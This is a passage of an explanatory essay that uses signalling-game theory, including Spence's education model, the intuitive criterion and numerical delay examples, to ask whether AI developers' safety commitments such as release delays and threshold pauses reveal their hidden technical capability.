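# Can safety commitments signal an AI developer's hidden technical capability?

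## What about a developer's capability is hidden, and what would count as a signal of it?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that match or come close to the most capable yet built. Examples include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Each knows things about its technology that outsiders do not, including how well its unreleased models perform, how it trained them, and how much better it expects the next ones to be. Economists call this asymmetric information.

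Several developers have made safety commitments, meaning public promises or acts that restrict what they may build, release or do, for the sake of safety. A developer may delay a model, keep it off the market, or promise to stop training once its models reach a stated level of danger. Besides the obvious question of whether the developer means such a commitment, there is the less obvious question of whether outsiders can learn anything from it about the developer's capability. Capability here means what the developer's best models and methods can do, including those it has not released.

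### Three readings of one delay

Suppose a developer finishes a model and announces that it will wait three months before selling it. One outsider may conclude that the model is unusually powerful, since a weak model would have little need for the wait. Another may conclude that the developer is bad at making models safe and needs three months for work that a rival would finish in one. A third may conclude that the developer cares more about harm than its rivals do and has given up three months of sales to avoid it.

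The first conclusion is about capability. The second is about safety skill, which is how well and how cheaply a developer can make a model of a given capability safe. The third is about concern, which is the weight a developer gives to avoiding harm. A developer can have a lot of one and little of another, and the delay alone is consistent with all three conclusions.

A halt may also have nothing to do with safety. In July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing its model Kimi K3. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that it did so because demand had exceeded its computing capacity for serving customers. If the company had called the halt a precaution, outsiders would have had some trouble telling that the cause was a capacity shortage.

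In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) studies how developers can show that their technology and way of working are likely to benefit society. She argues that a statement of ethical commitment cannot do this alone, because it is informative only if the developers who make such statements actually behave better. Similarly, a commitment is informative about capability only if more and less capable developers make it at different rates.

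### What outsiders can see in late 2026

Outsiders can measure a released model fairly well. Anyone who pays for access can run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, it scored 57 and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Taboga also lists its speed (32.9 tokens, or word fragments, per second) and the cost of running the whole index on it ($2,437).

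Markets observe benchmarks, as Taboga notes, but a benchmark score is an imperfect measure of capability. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Taboga points out that this may bring benchmark scores close to the rival's without transferring the rival model's ability to recover from its own mistakes. He calculates that if a copied model has a small probability ε of straying from the original's path at each step, it has a probability of 1 − (1 − ε)^T of straying at least once in T steps. With ε at 1%, that is about 5% over five steps and 63% over a hundred. Two models can therefore look alike on short tests but differ a good deal on long tasks.

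*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement in 2026. During that time, Anthropic's public models did not show the company's full capability.

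*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why a lag of this kind matters between rivals. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g within that range. Firms that hold themselves back to the pace of safety research also move at g. If rivals can see a firm's progress only after a lag of length L, the firm can run at full speed for that long before anyone notices and build a lead of L × (1 − g), which grows in proportion to the lag. If g were one half, to take an illustrative value, a six-week lag would hide a lead equal to three weeks of full-speed work.

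A few outsiders do see some of what developers keep private. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it relies on companies for access. Such an evaluator can narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what the public knows, for the period it covers and to the extent that the developer cooperates.

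Training methods are harder to observe than models. The clearest evidence that outsiders care about them came when DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that training the base model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while the Stanford AI Index put the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $79 million. Between 24 and 27 January, the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, fell by 17%. Taboga reads the fall as a response more to the claim of cheap training than to R1's test scores, though he warns that other news came out in the same days and that he has not isolated the effect. He also notes that DeepSeek's efficiency was mostly self-reported and that later analyses cast doubt on it. Investors seem to have reacted strongly to a claim about hidden methods that they could not check.

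Developers may also be holding back models on purpose. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators have speculated that American developers keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga finds the timing consistent with that but adds that no public evidence confirms it. The timing is just as consistent with a release that Anthropic had already planned for that week. Since developers normally use a model internally first, they nearly always have something better than their public product in the weeks before a launch. The speculation is that they deliberately hold models back for longer than testing requires.

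The size of a developer's lead is the hardest thing to know, because it depends on both what rivals have released and what they haven't. A developer knows its own capability but has to guess at its rivals', so a commitment can reveal at most the developer's estimate of its lead.

### How an act changes a belief

In game theory, a signal is an observable act from which outsiders infer something they cannot observe. The sender, here the developer, knows something about itself, called its type. The receiver, here any outsider, does not know the type but sees what the sender does and forms a belief, which is a probability for each type the sender might be. To keep things simple, the examples use only two types, a strong developer with high hidden capability and a weak developer with low hidden capability.

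Bayes' rule gives the right way to revise a belief. Suppose, for example, that 100 developers look the same from outside and 30 of them are strong. An outsider should start with a 30% belief that any one of them is strong. If 80% of the strong developers and 20% of the weak ones make a certain safety commitment, then 24 strong and 14 weak developers make it. Seeing the commitment should therefore raise the outsider's belief to 24/38, or about 63%. Of the 62 developers that don't make it, only 6 are strong, so not seeing the commitment should lower the belief to about 10%.

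If 80% of the weak developers also make the commitment, 24 of the 80 developers that make it are strong. That is 30%, the same as the share among all developers, so the outsider has learned nothing. The effect of seeing the commitment depends only on the ratio between the rates at which strong and weak developers make it. Rates of 8% and 2% would raise the belief to 63%, just as 80% and 20% do.

### When words are enough

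A developer whose capability is hidden could say how capable it is. Economists call such a statement cheap talk if it is costless, binds nobody and cannot be verified (Farrell 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Cheap talk can still convey information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) explains when it does, using the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and Rayco, a company that does not know it and has two jobs to fill, one demanding and one easy.

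In the first version of the story, an able Sally values the demanding job at 2 and the easy one, which bores her, at 0. A less able Sally values the demanding job at 0, because it overwhelms her, and the easy one at 1. Neither Sally gains by lying, so Rayco can ask her and believe the answer. Farrell and Rabin then change one number. The demanding job now pays better and is hard to monitor, so a less able Sally also values it at 2. Both Sallys will claim high ability, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

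In a middle case, Sally wants Rayco to think she is somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she cannot handle. Vague statements can then carry some information. If Rayco recognises only a few broad grades of ability, claiming the next grade up may exaggerate her ability more than she wants.

A developer that talks to investors about its unreleased models is in much the same position as Sally in the second version. It wants investors to think well of it whatever it has in the laboratory, so they learn very little from its praise for its next model. (Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less than this reasoning predicts.) A safety commitment also begins as words. Whether it remains cheap talk depends on whether the developer loses anything by making or breaking it, and on whether anyone could tell if it were broken.

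### Spence's education example

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic account of how an act can credibly convey what words cannot. In its example, an employer cannot tell less able applicants, who produce 1 unit of value, from able ones, who produce 2. Applicants can get education, which in this example does not increase what they produce. Getting y units of education takes a less able applicant y in money, time and effort combined, but takes an able one only y/2.

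Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least a certain amount of education, y*, are able and that the rest are not, so he offers the educated a wage of 2 and the others a wage of 1. A less able applicant would net 2 − y* with the education and 1 without it, so he skips it if y* is above 1. An able applicant would net 2 − y*/2 with it and 1 without it, so he gets it if y* is below 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, the able get educated and the less able do not, and the new employees' performance confirms the employer's belief. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently and experience does not contradict anyone's beliefs. It is a separating equilibrium because the two types act differently, which reveals who is able. It works because the same education costs the able less, which economists call the single-crossing condition.

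Other stable outcomes are possible with the same people and costs. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, so the act reveals nothing about type. In a semi-separating equilibrium, some of the less able copy the able, so the act only partly reveals type. In the table, half the applicants are able. Spence works out the separating and pooling cases in general form. The semi-separating row applies his costs to a case in which a quarter of the less able copy the able.

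| Outcome | Education required (y*) | Who buys it | Wage with it | Wage without it | Chance that an educated applicant is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | 1.5 | All the able | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Semi-separating | 0.8 | All the able, a quarter of the less able | 1.8 | 1 | 80% |
| Pooling with education | 0.4 | Everyone | 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Pooling without education | 1.5 | Nobody | 2 (nobody earns it) | 1.5 | No cases to judge by |

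The first and last rows require the same education, but the employer interprets its absence differently. In the first row, he assumes an applicant without it is less able and offers 1. In the last, he assumes the same applicant is of average ability and offers 1.5, so an able applicant will not spend 0.75 on education to earn an extra 0.5. How much an act reveals therefore depends on what outsiders infer about those who do not perform it, as well as on its cost.

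When every developer in an industry has published some safety policy, the situation may resemble pooling with education. In that case, every applicant gets an education, none dares to stop, and the employer learns nothing from it. Spence observes that this can happen even when education costs both groups the same. Separation can also leave able applicants worse off than no signalling. If half the applicants are able and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. Under separation at y* = 1.5, the able end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and the less able with 1.

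Spence adds two restrictions that bear on safety commitments. First, a signal may be available only in certain amounts. If applicants could buy only 1 or 3 units of education, 1 unit would not distinguish the able applicants, and 3 would cost them more than they would gain from the higher wage, so education would not separate them from the less able. Second, a trait can signal one ability without signalling another, because it may be easier to acquire for people with the first ability but not for people with the second. A delay that is easier for developers with good safety skill could reveal that skill without revealing their capability.

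He also distinguishes signals from indices, which are observable traits that the sender cannot change. He gives a worker's past record as one example. A developer's record of past releases is an index in this sense, and outsiders use it to form their initial belief about the developer's capability, before it makes any commitment.

AI development differs from the markets in Spence's model in two ways. Spence wrote about markets with many senders, each of whom appears so seldom that a reputation for honest signalling is not worth building. Frontier developers are few and make announcements often, so reputation may make a promise more credible even if the developer gives up little at first by making it. Spence's employer also eventually finds out how productive each worker is and corrects his beliefs. Outsiders can do the same when a delayed model goes on sale, but they may never get the chance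 with a model that the developer never releases, so a mistaken belief about it can last.

### Whom a developer might want to impress

Rosenstock names AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators as receivers of developers' signals. Investors also belong on the list, because they have large sums at stake. Over the three days around the release of Kimi K3, shares in two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17% respectively. Taboga interprets the falls as a response to the arrival of another credible supplier, while again cautioning about other news. Customers and recruits also have reason to prefer a strong developer, though some customers care more about other things. According to Taboga, banks, hospitals and public administrations look for documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable. A commitment might win them over without changing their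 view of any developer's capability.

It is less clear that a developer wants to look strong to regulators and rivals. A regulator that believes a developer has a dangerous model may restrict it. Rivals may speed up. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh construct to sustain restraint, a firm races if it sees the other pull ahead. A public commitment reaches all these audiences at once, and as Rosenstock notes, the same signal can mean different things to different receivers. A developer may therefore avoid an act that would impress its investors because of how its rivals or regulator would interpret it.

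A safety commitment signals hidden capability if it should change how probable an outsider thinks it is that the developer's hidden capability is high, when the outsider already knows everything public about the developer, including its released models, their scores and its record. By Bayes' rule, the size of that change depends on how much more or less often strong developers make the commitment than weak developers with the same safety skill and concern. If the rates differ only because capable developers also happen to be more careful, the commitment is primarily evidence of care, and it is evidence of capability only as long as the two go together.

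## When does a commitment separate strong developers from weak ones?

Strong developers make a commitment more often than weak ones if only strong developers gain from making it. An example with two types of developer and round numbers shows when that happens.

### A promised delay

Suppose a developer has finished an AI model that outsiders cannot test, and it can promise to delay release by d months. Assume that it keeps the promise. Outsiders see the length of the delay and estimate the probability p that the developer is strong. A reputation for strength brings better terms from investors and easier hiring. It is worth 10p to the developer, from 0 if outsiders are certain that the developer is weak to 10 if they are certain that it is strong. Each month of delay reduces the payoff by 1 for a strong developer and by 2.5 for a weak one, so the strong developer's payoff is 10p − d and the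 weak developer's is 10p − 2.5d.

Suppose outsiders believe that any developer promising a delay of at least d* months is strong and that the rest are weak. A developer that wants to look strong will promise exactly d* months, since a longer delay would lower its payoff without changing what outsiders believe. The weak developer gets 10 − 2.5d* if it copies the strong one and 0 if it promises nothing, so it does not copy once d* reaches 4. (At exactly 4 it is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then does not copy.) The strong developer gets 10 − d* with the delay and 0 without it, so it is willing to delay as long as d* is no more than 10. Any d* from 4 to 10 months therefore separates the two types. If d* is 7, for example, the strong developer gets 3, a weak developer that copied it would lose 7.5, and outsiders who see a seven-month delay are right to think the developer is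 strong.

Outsiders are just as certain after four months as after seven, so the strong developer gains nothing from the last three months. The shortest delay that separates strong developers from weak ones is 4 months, which leaves the strong developer 6. Economists call this least-cost separation, or the Riley outcome, after the economist who singled it out in 1979.

### What cheaper imitation does

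If the weak developer lost 1.25 per month of delay instead of 2.5, it would copy a four-month delay, because it would lose 5 and gain 10. To deter it, the strong developer would have to promise 8 months, leaving itself only 2. The strong developer would lose 4 more than before, even though nothing about it had changed and outsiders were exactly as certain as before. If the weak developer lost only 1 per month, the required delay would be 10 months and the strong developer would have nothing left.

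In general, the shortest delay that separates the two developers is 10 divided by the weak developer's monthly cost. The strong developer keeps 10 × (1 − r), where r is its own monthly cost divided by the weak developer's. If both monthly costs halve, to 0.5 and 1.25, the delay doubles to 8 months, but the strong developer still keeps 6. An eight-month delay is therefore no better evidence of strength than a four-month one if each is just long enough to deter the weak developer from copying it.

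The required delay also grows with the value of the reputation. If a reputation for strength were worth 20 rather than 10, a weak developer would accept a loss of 10 from a four-month delay, and separating strong developers from weak ones would again require a delay of 8 months. A delay that distinguished strong developers when investors had little money at stake may stop doing so when they have a lot.

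Outsiders learn nothing more from these extra months, so in that narrow sense the months are wasted. The public gains if the developer spends them on tests that prevent harm, but the payoffs here don't include that gain.

A strong developer can find it harder to distinguish itself from a close rival than from a weak one, and it may have to give up quite a lot to do so even if nobody would mistake it for a laggard. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) constructs the least costly separation for any number of types. The weakest type does what it would do if everyone knew its type, and each stronger type chooses the least costly signal that the type just below it would not copy. If the example also includes a middling developer that pays 1.25 for each month of delay and has a reputation worth 5 once outsiders recognise it as middling, that developer must delay 2 months to deter the weak one, for which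 2 months of delay cost 5. This leaves the middling developer with 2.5, so it will copy the strong developer only if it would get more than that. Copying a 6-month delay would give it 10 − 1.25 × 6 = 2.5, so the strong developer has to delay 6 months instead of 4, and it keeps 4 instead of 6.

### Why cost alone is not enough

A commitment separates strong developers from weak ones only if it hurts the weak ones more. Suppose instead that strong and weak developers each lose 2.5 for every month of delay, and that each stands to gain 10 by committing. Both will accept a three-month delay, which loses them 7.5, and both will refuse a five-month delay, which loses them 12.5. At four months both are indifferent, so no length of delay attracts only the strong developer. Raising the monthly loss to 100 would not help, because it would only shorten the delay that either is willing to accept. If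 delay hurt the strong developer more, as it may with some commitments, any delay long enough to deter the weak developer would also deter the strong one.

If a developer can prove that a delay cost it $500 million, outsiders learn that it had some reason to accept that cost. To infer anything about its capability, they also need to know roughly what the same delay would have cost a less capable developer.

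The formal version of this requirement is the single-crossing condition. Let U(t, s, a) be the payoff of a sender of type t that sends signal s and receives response a. Sobel's definition is that for any type t′ stronger than t, and any signal s′ greater than s:

if U(t, s, a) ≤ U(t, s′, a′), then U(t′, s, a) < U(t′, s′, a′).

In the example, s and s′ are a shorter and a longer delay, and a and a′ are the reputations that go with them. Whenever a weak developer likes the longer delay with the better reputation at least as much as the shorter delay with the worse one, a strong developer must strictly prefer the longer delay.

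A weak developer will accept another month of delay only if it raises outsiders' belief by at least 25 percentage points, the rise needed to earn back the 2.5 it loses by waiting. A strong developer will accept the month for a rise of 10 points. On a graph of belief against months of delay, each type has indifference lines, which join the combinations it likes equally well. The weak developer's lines are steeper, so one of its lines can cross one of the strong developer's only once, which is why this is called the single-crossing condition.

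Because the rate is what matters, a difference in benefits can separate the developers just as a difference in costs can. If a month costs both developers 2.5 but the strong one gains 25 from a reputation for strength, perhaps because it has more to sell, it will still accept the month for 10 points. The separating range is again 4 to 10 months. When the benefits are equal, as the rest of the example assumes, the condition is simply that each extra month must cost the strong developer less than the weak one.

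Kreps and Sobel (1994) show in *Signalling* that, under single crossing alone, a stronger type sends at least as high a signal as a weaker one in any equilibrium. A weak developer will therefore never delay longer than a strong one, but the two may well delay equally long.

### Many outcomes from the same numbers

As in Spence's job market, the same costs allow several outcomes. Economists usually use perfect Bayesian equilibrium to judge which combinations of belief and behaviour are consistent. An equilibrium consists of a plan for each type of developer, together with what outsiders would believe and how they would respond after every delay they might see.

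Each type's plan must be the best available to it given how outsiders respond, and outsiders' responses must be the best available to them given their beliefs. In the example, competing investors therefore offer terms that match what they expect the developer to be worth. Finally, beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. It does not apply to a delay that neither type ever chooses, because the share of strong developers among those that choose it is zero divided by zero. The definition allows any belief for such a delay.

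Perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not allow every response, however. Kreps and Sobel give the example of a receiver who threatens to "blow up the world" on receiving a certain message. If the threat works, nobody sends the message, so nobody finds out whether the receiver was serious. The threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium, which only requires each side to do its best against what the other is doing. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes it because no belief about the sender would make blowing up the world the receiver's best response.

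Now suppose that 60% of developers are strong and that no developer, strong or weak, promises any delay. Outsiders learn nothing from this, so they keep their 60% belief and each developer gets 6. Whether a developer would gain by promising a delay depends on how outsiders would interpret it. If they would conclude that the developer is weak, it would lose its 6 and bear the burden of the delay as well. So no developer promises a delay, and outsiders never see one that could correct their belief about what it means. This outcome, called pooling at zero delay, is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

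In other equilibria, all developers delay by the same amount because outsiders would see a shorter delay as a sign of weakness. This shared delay can last up to 2.4 months, at which point a weak developer loses 6 from the delay and gains 6 from the reputation. Delays between 2.4 and 4 months are also possible if only some weak developers copy the strong ones. Including the separating equilibria, the strong developer's delay could be anywhere from 0 to 10 months.

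Knowing the costs is therefore not enough to predict behaviour. Sobel observes that without some further restriction, equilibrium theory predicts little more than that stronger types send signals at least as high as weaker ones and that the weakest type does no worse than if outsiders knew its type. Any further prediction depends on how outsiders would interpret acts that no developer takes in equilibrium. This is a practical problem for a developer considering a commitment that no other developer has made, since it has no record of how outsiders interpret such a commitment.

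### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, propose several ways to narrow the possible equilibria by restricting what outsiders may believe after an unexpected act. Under the best known, the intuitive criterion, outsiders should not attribute such an act to a type that could not possibly gain from it.

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) explains the criterion as a two-step test. The test starts from pooling at zero delay, where each developer gets 6, and one developer then unexpectedly promises a delay of d months. The first step is to see which types could gain if outsiders had the most favourable reaction, certainty that the developer was strong. A weak developer would get 10 − 2.5d, which is less than 6 if the delay is above 1.6 months. A strong developer would get 10 − d, which is more than 6 if the delay is below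 4 months. Only a strong developer could therefore gain from promising a delay between 1.6 and 4 months.

In the second step, outsiders work this out and attribute the delay to a strong developer. A strong developer that promises 2 months then gets 8, up from 6, while a weak one would get only 5 by making the same promise. Strong developers will therefore promise the delay, so pooling at zero delay fails the test.

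Pooling at any longer delay fails for the same reason. If everybody delays 1 month, an additional delay of between 1.6 and 4 months would again tempt only strong developers. The criterion also removes separating outcomes with unnecessarily long delays. Suppose outsiders require 7 months and a developer promises only 5. The developer cannot be weak, because a weak developer would lose from a 5-month delay even if outsiders believed it was strong. Outsiders should therefore accept 5 months, or any other delay above 4, as proof of strength. Only the Riley outcome remains, in which strong developers delay 4 months and weak ones do not delay.

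Eső and Schummer (2009) reach the same outcome by a different route in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*. They consider deviations that outsiders could attribute to exactly one set of types, those that would gain from deviating whatever outsiders believed about which type in the set they faced. They find that only the Riley outcome is immune to such deviations in a broad class of signalling games that includes this example.

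With three or more types, the intuitive criterion often leaves several possible outcomes, so economists turn to stricter tests. Under a common one, called D1, outsiders rule out a type as the source of an act if another type would gain from that act under a wider range of responses. *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990) gives conditions under which a related test leaves a single outcome. In the example with the middling developer, D1 selects the delays of 0, 2 and 6 months worked out above.

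Pooling can survive if the signal has an upper limit. Suppose that developers could not credibly promise to hold back a model for more than 2 months, perhaps because nobody expects plans to last longer than that in such a fast-moving industry. If everybody promised 2 months, a strong developer could not credibly promise more, and the outcome would pass the intuitive criterion. Kreps and Sobel have to rule out this exception by assumption to guarantee separation. The exception may be important for AI developers because their models go out of date quickly.

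### When the strong would rather nobody signalled

The intuitive criterion selects the four-month delay whatever the share of strong developers, even though developers' preferences depend heavily on that share. If 80% are strong and nobody commits to a delay, each developer gets 8. If only strong developers commit to the four-month delay, they get 6 each and weak ones get 0, so both types would prefer that nobody commit. A strong developer cannot bring that about alone, because it would get 0 by not committing as long as outsiders assume that developers who don't commit are weak.

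Spence's general condition is that strong senders can gain from signalling only if the share of weak senders is greater than the strong sender's cost divided by the weak sender's. With monthly costs of 1 and 2.5, that ratio is 0.4, so strong developers gain if more than 40% of developers are weak. At exactly 40%, their payoff is 6 with or without signalling. If the weak developer's cost falls to 1.25, the ratio rises to 0.8, and strong developers gain only if they make up less than a fifth of the industry. Lowering the weak developer's cost therefore lengthens the delay and makes it more likely that strong developers would be better off if no one signalled.

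Kreps and Sobel find it hard to accept that a few bad types should matter so much. In their example, 99% of the cars in a used-car market are good, and sellers can offer warranties. Under the criterion, owners of good cars must still offer large warranties to distinguish themselves from the other 1%. The same is true of developers. If 99% of them are strong, silence is worth 9.9 to each strong developer, but the criterion rules it out because a delay of about two days would tempt only the strong. The only outcome the criterion allows is a four-month delay, which leaves the strong with 6. If there were no weak developers at all, there would be no delay.

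### Do outsiders really reason this way?

Cho and Kreps conceded in their paper that the criterion "is not completely intuitive", and they reported an objection to it by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Zeng explains the objection in detail, and it applies directly to the developers.

Suppose that, in the earlier case where 60% of developers are strong and nobody delays, strong developers switch to a two-month delay. Under the criterion, outsiders conclude that any developer that delays is strong. But they should then also conclude that any developer that stays silent is weak, which reduces the value of silence to a weak developer from 6 to 0. A weak developer would get 10 − 5 = 5 by copying the delay, so it copies. Outsiders who foresee this will not treat the delay as proof of strength and will still believe that a developer has a 60% chance of being strong. A strong developer then gets 6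 − 2 = 4 from delaying, which is less than the 6 it started with, so it has no reason to delay.

On this view, the criterion goes wrong because it changes what outsiders believe about the delay but not what they believe about silence. Kreps and Sobel report a similar criticism, that the criterion assumes players can count on an equilibrium's payoffs even while it is used to argue that the equilibrium would not last.

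Several economists have proposed rules that avoid the problem by comparing whole equilibria. *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) proposes one called undefeated equilibrium. Under this rule, outsiders who see an unexpected act interpret it, if they can, as an attempt by some types to move to another equilibrium that those types prefer. Zeng points out that this typically leaves more than one outcome in games like Spence's, and he proposes a rule that leaves one. He argues that because the sender moves first, the receiver should expect it to choose the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff. In a game with two types, this is the equilibrium that is best for the strong type or, if several are equally good for the strong type, the one among them that the weak type prefers. The table applies both his rule and the intuitive criterion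 to the developers.

| Share of strong developers | Payoff to each if nobody delays | Payoff to strong and weak under four-month separation | Outcome under the intuitive criterion | Outcome under Zeng's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 6 and 0 | Separation | Separation |
| 60% | 6 | 6 and 0 | Separation | Nobody delays |
| 80% | 8 | 6 and 0 | Separation | Nobody delays |
| 99% | 9.9 | 6 and 0 | Separation | Nobody delays |

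Zeng's rule seems the more plausible of the two when most developers are strong. A company that outsiders already rate highly has little reason to give up four months of sales to win over the few who doubt it. If that is right, a delay is most likely to signal capability when outsiders are sceptical about most of the developers who might delay. The choice of rule also determines whether outsiders should treat silence as evidence against a developer.

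Outsiders can apply either rule only if they know the value of the reputation and the monthly costs of both types, and Zeng's rule also requires the share of strong developers. Mistakes about the weak developer's cost are particularly serious. Suppose outsiders think a month of delay costs a weak developer 2.5 when it really costs 1.25. They will take a four-month delay as proof of strength, so a weak developer can gain 10 at a cost of 5.

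A partial answer is that people may learn the right beliefs without doing any of this reasoning. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) describes a large population in which patient young senders try out different signals to see how receivers react. Receivers therefore see signals that would otherwise never be sent, which limits the beliefs they can end up with and rules out some of the unintuitive equilibria. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) defines a class of equilibria that all pass the intuitive criterion and also meet a stricter standard. The criterion doesn't address which of two types is more likely to have sent an unexpected signal if both could gain from it, but the equilibria in this class can depend on that.

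Learning of this kind takes many senders and many attempts, and frontier AI has few of either. A developer cannot repeatedly hold back models just to see how investors react, and its costs and rivals may have changed by the time it has a second model to hold back. Outsiders who face a new kind of commitment therefore have no past experience with it, and their inferences depend mostly on their own estimate of what the same commitment would have cost a weak developer.

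## Which safety commitments cost a strong developer less than a weak one?

In the examples so far, each month of delay cost the strong developer less than the weak one, but real developers may not fit that pattern. A strong developer normally has the better product, so it gives up more sales by keeping it off the market. But it may also be far enough ahead to wait without a rival passing it. Other safety commitments have different costs, and the table sorts four common kinds by who bears most of the cost.

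| Commitment | Who bears most of the cost | What makes it cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model | Developers with large sales to lose or a rival close behind | A long lead |
| Promising to pause at a danger threshold | Developers that expect to reach the threshold | Low capability |
| Spending on safety research | Developers short of money or safety skill | Wealth or safety skill |
| Accepting liability for failures | Developers with unreliable models and assets to lose | Reliable models, or few assets |

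### Delay and the size of a lead

Suppose the strong developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and gives up 3 for each month it delays. The weak developer has a poorer product, so it gives up only 1 a month, but it is just one month ahead of the next rival. It loses 10 if that rival overtakes it. A reputation for strength is again worth 10.

| Delay | Cost to the strong developer | Cost to the weak developer | Who would accept it for a gain of 10 |
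|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 1 | Both |
| 2 months | 6 | 12 | Only the strong developer |
| 3 months | 9 | 13 | Only the strong developer |
| 4 months | 12 | 14 | Neither |
| 6 months | 18 | 16 | Neither |

Once the delay passes one month, the weak developer's cost jumps from 1 to 11, which is more than the reputation is worth. The strong developer can keep delaying until its cost reaches 10, at about 3.3 months. A delay of more than one month and up to about 3.3 months therefore distinguishes the strong developer from the weak one.

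The single-crossing condition does not hold here. The strong developer loses more than the weak one from a delay of up to a month, less from a delay of one to five months, and more again from a longer one. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a longer delay is better evidence of strength. With these numbers, no developer would wait six months to improve its reputation, so one that did must have another reason.

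Here, a more valuable reputation can make it impossible for a delay to signal capability, whereas in the simpler example it only lengthened the delay. If the reputation is worth 12, the weak developer will accept being overtaken and copy any delay shorter than 2 months, so only delays of 2 to 4 months distinguish the strong developer from the weak one. If it is worth 15, only a 5-month delay works, and it leaves the strong developer with no net gain. Above 15, no delay works.

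The result depends heavily on how likely the weak developer thinks it is that a delay would let the rival behind it pass. If it puts the chance at 50% for a two-month delay, it expects to lose 7 (2 from the delay itself and 5 from the risk of being passed), and it copies the strong developer. It is deterred only if it puts the chance at 80% or more. Developers can only guess at their rivals' unreleased work, so some will guess wrong.

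The delay reveals a long lead, which is only part of capability. A very capable developer with an equally capable rival a month behind would lose 16 from a two-month delay, even more than the weak developer does. Outsiders would be wrong to take its refusal to wait as a sign of low capability.

If every developer pauses for two months, none overtakes another, so the weak developer loses 2 and the strong one loses 6. Agreeing to an industry-wide pause is therefore not evidence of strength, though it may be good evidence of concern.

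Even the length of a delay can be hard to establish. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pre-training of its next flagship model. Pre-training is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some of the lost time. Outsiders cannot see how much time this research recovers. A delay of six weeks, or about a month and a half, would be enough to separate the two developers in the example. But if the research recovered a third of it, the real delay would be about one month, which is short enough for the weak developer to copy.

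### Promises to pause at a threshold

A conditional commitment binds a developer only if a stated capability or risk threshold is reached. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called these "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays its work if they are not ready. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published frontier safety frameworks, which link capability thresholds to required safeguards.

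The primer's main example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. A developer with such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

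Developers test whether a model has the capability, mostly with tasks that are much easier than making a weapon. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may not have reached it. Some developers therefore apply the safeguards when the tests suggest that the model is near the threshold.

Suppose a pause costs any developer 20. A strong developer has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold while the promise is in force, and a weak one has a 5% chance. Signing then has an expected cost of 10 for the strong developer and 1 for the weak one, which is the opposite of what separation requires. For the expected costs to be equal, a pause would have to cost the weak developer 200, ten times what it costs the strong one.

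No developer in this example would sign merely to look strong. If outsiders took a signature as proof of strength, a weak developer would gain 9 by signing and a strong one would gain nothing, so the signatures would soon come from weak developers and outsiders would stop believing them. Developers that sign must have other reasons, such as goodwill from customers or hopes of influencing regulation. If that goodwill is worth 5 to every developer and outsiders draw no conclusions about capability, only weak developers sign, and an outsider who noticed this would treat a signature as evidence of weakness.

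The Carnegie primer recommends conditional commitments partly because people expect different burdens from them. Those who think the dangerous capability could arrive soon can expect real safeguards, while those who think it is far off can expect little more than the trouble of running tests. This makes the commitments an attractive compromise, but it also means that a developer can sign because it does not expect its own models to become dangerous.

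Strong developers reach the threshold ten times as often as weak ones. If outsiders start from even odds, learning that a developer has reached the threshold should raise their belief that the developer is strong to 0.5/0.55, or 91%. How much they learn depends on where the threshold is, as the table shows for three sets of probabilities.

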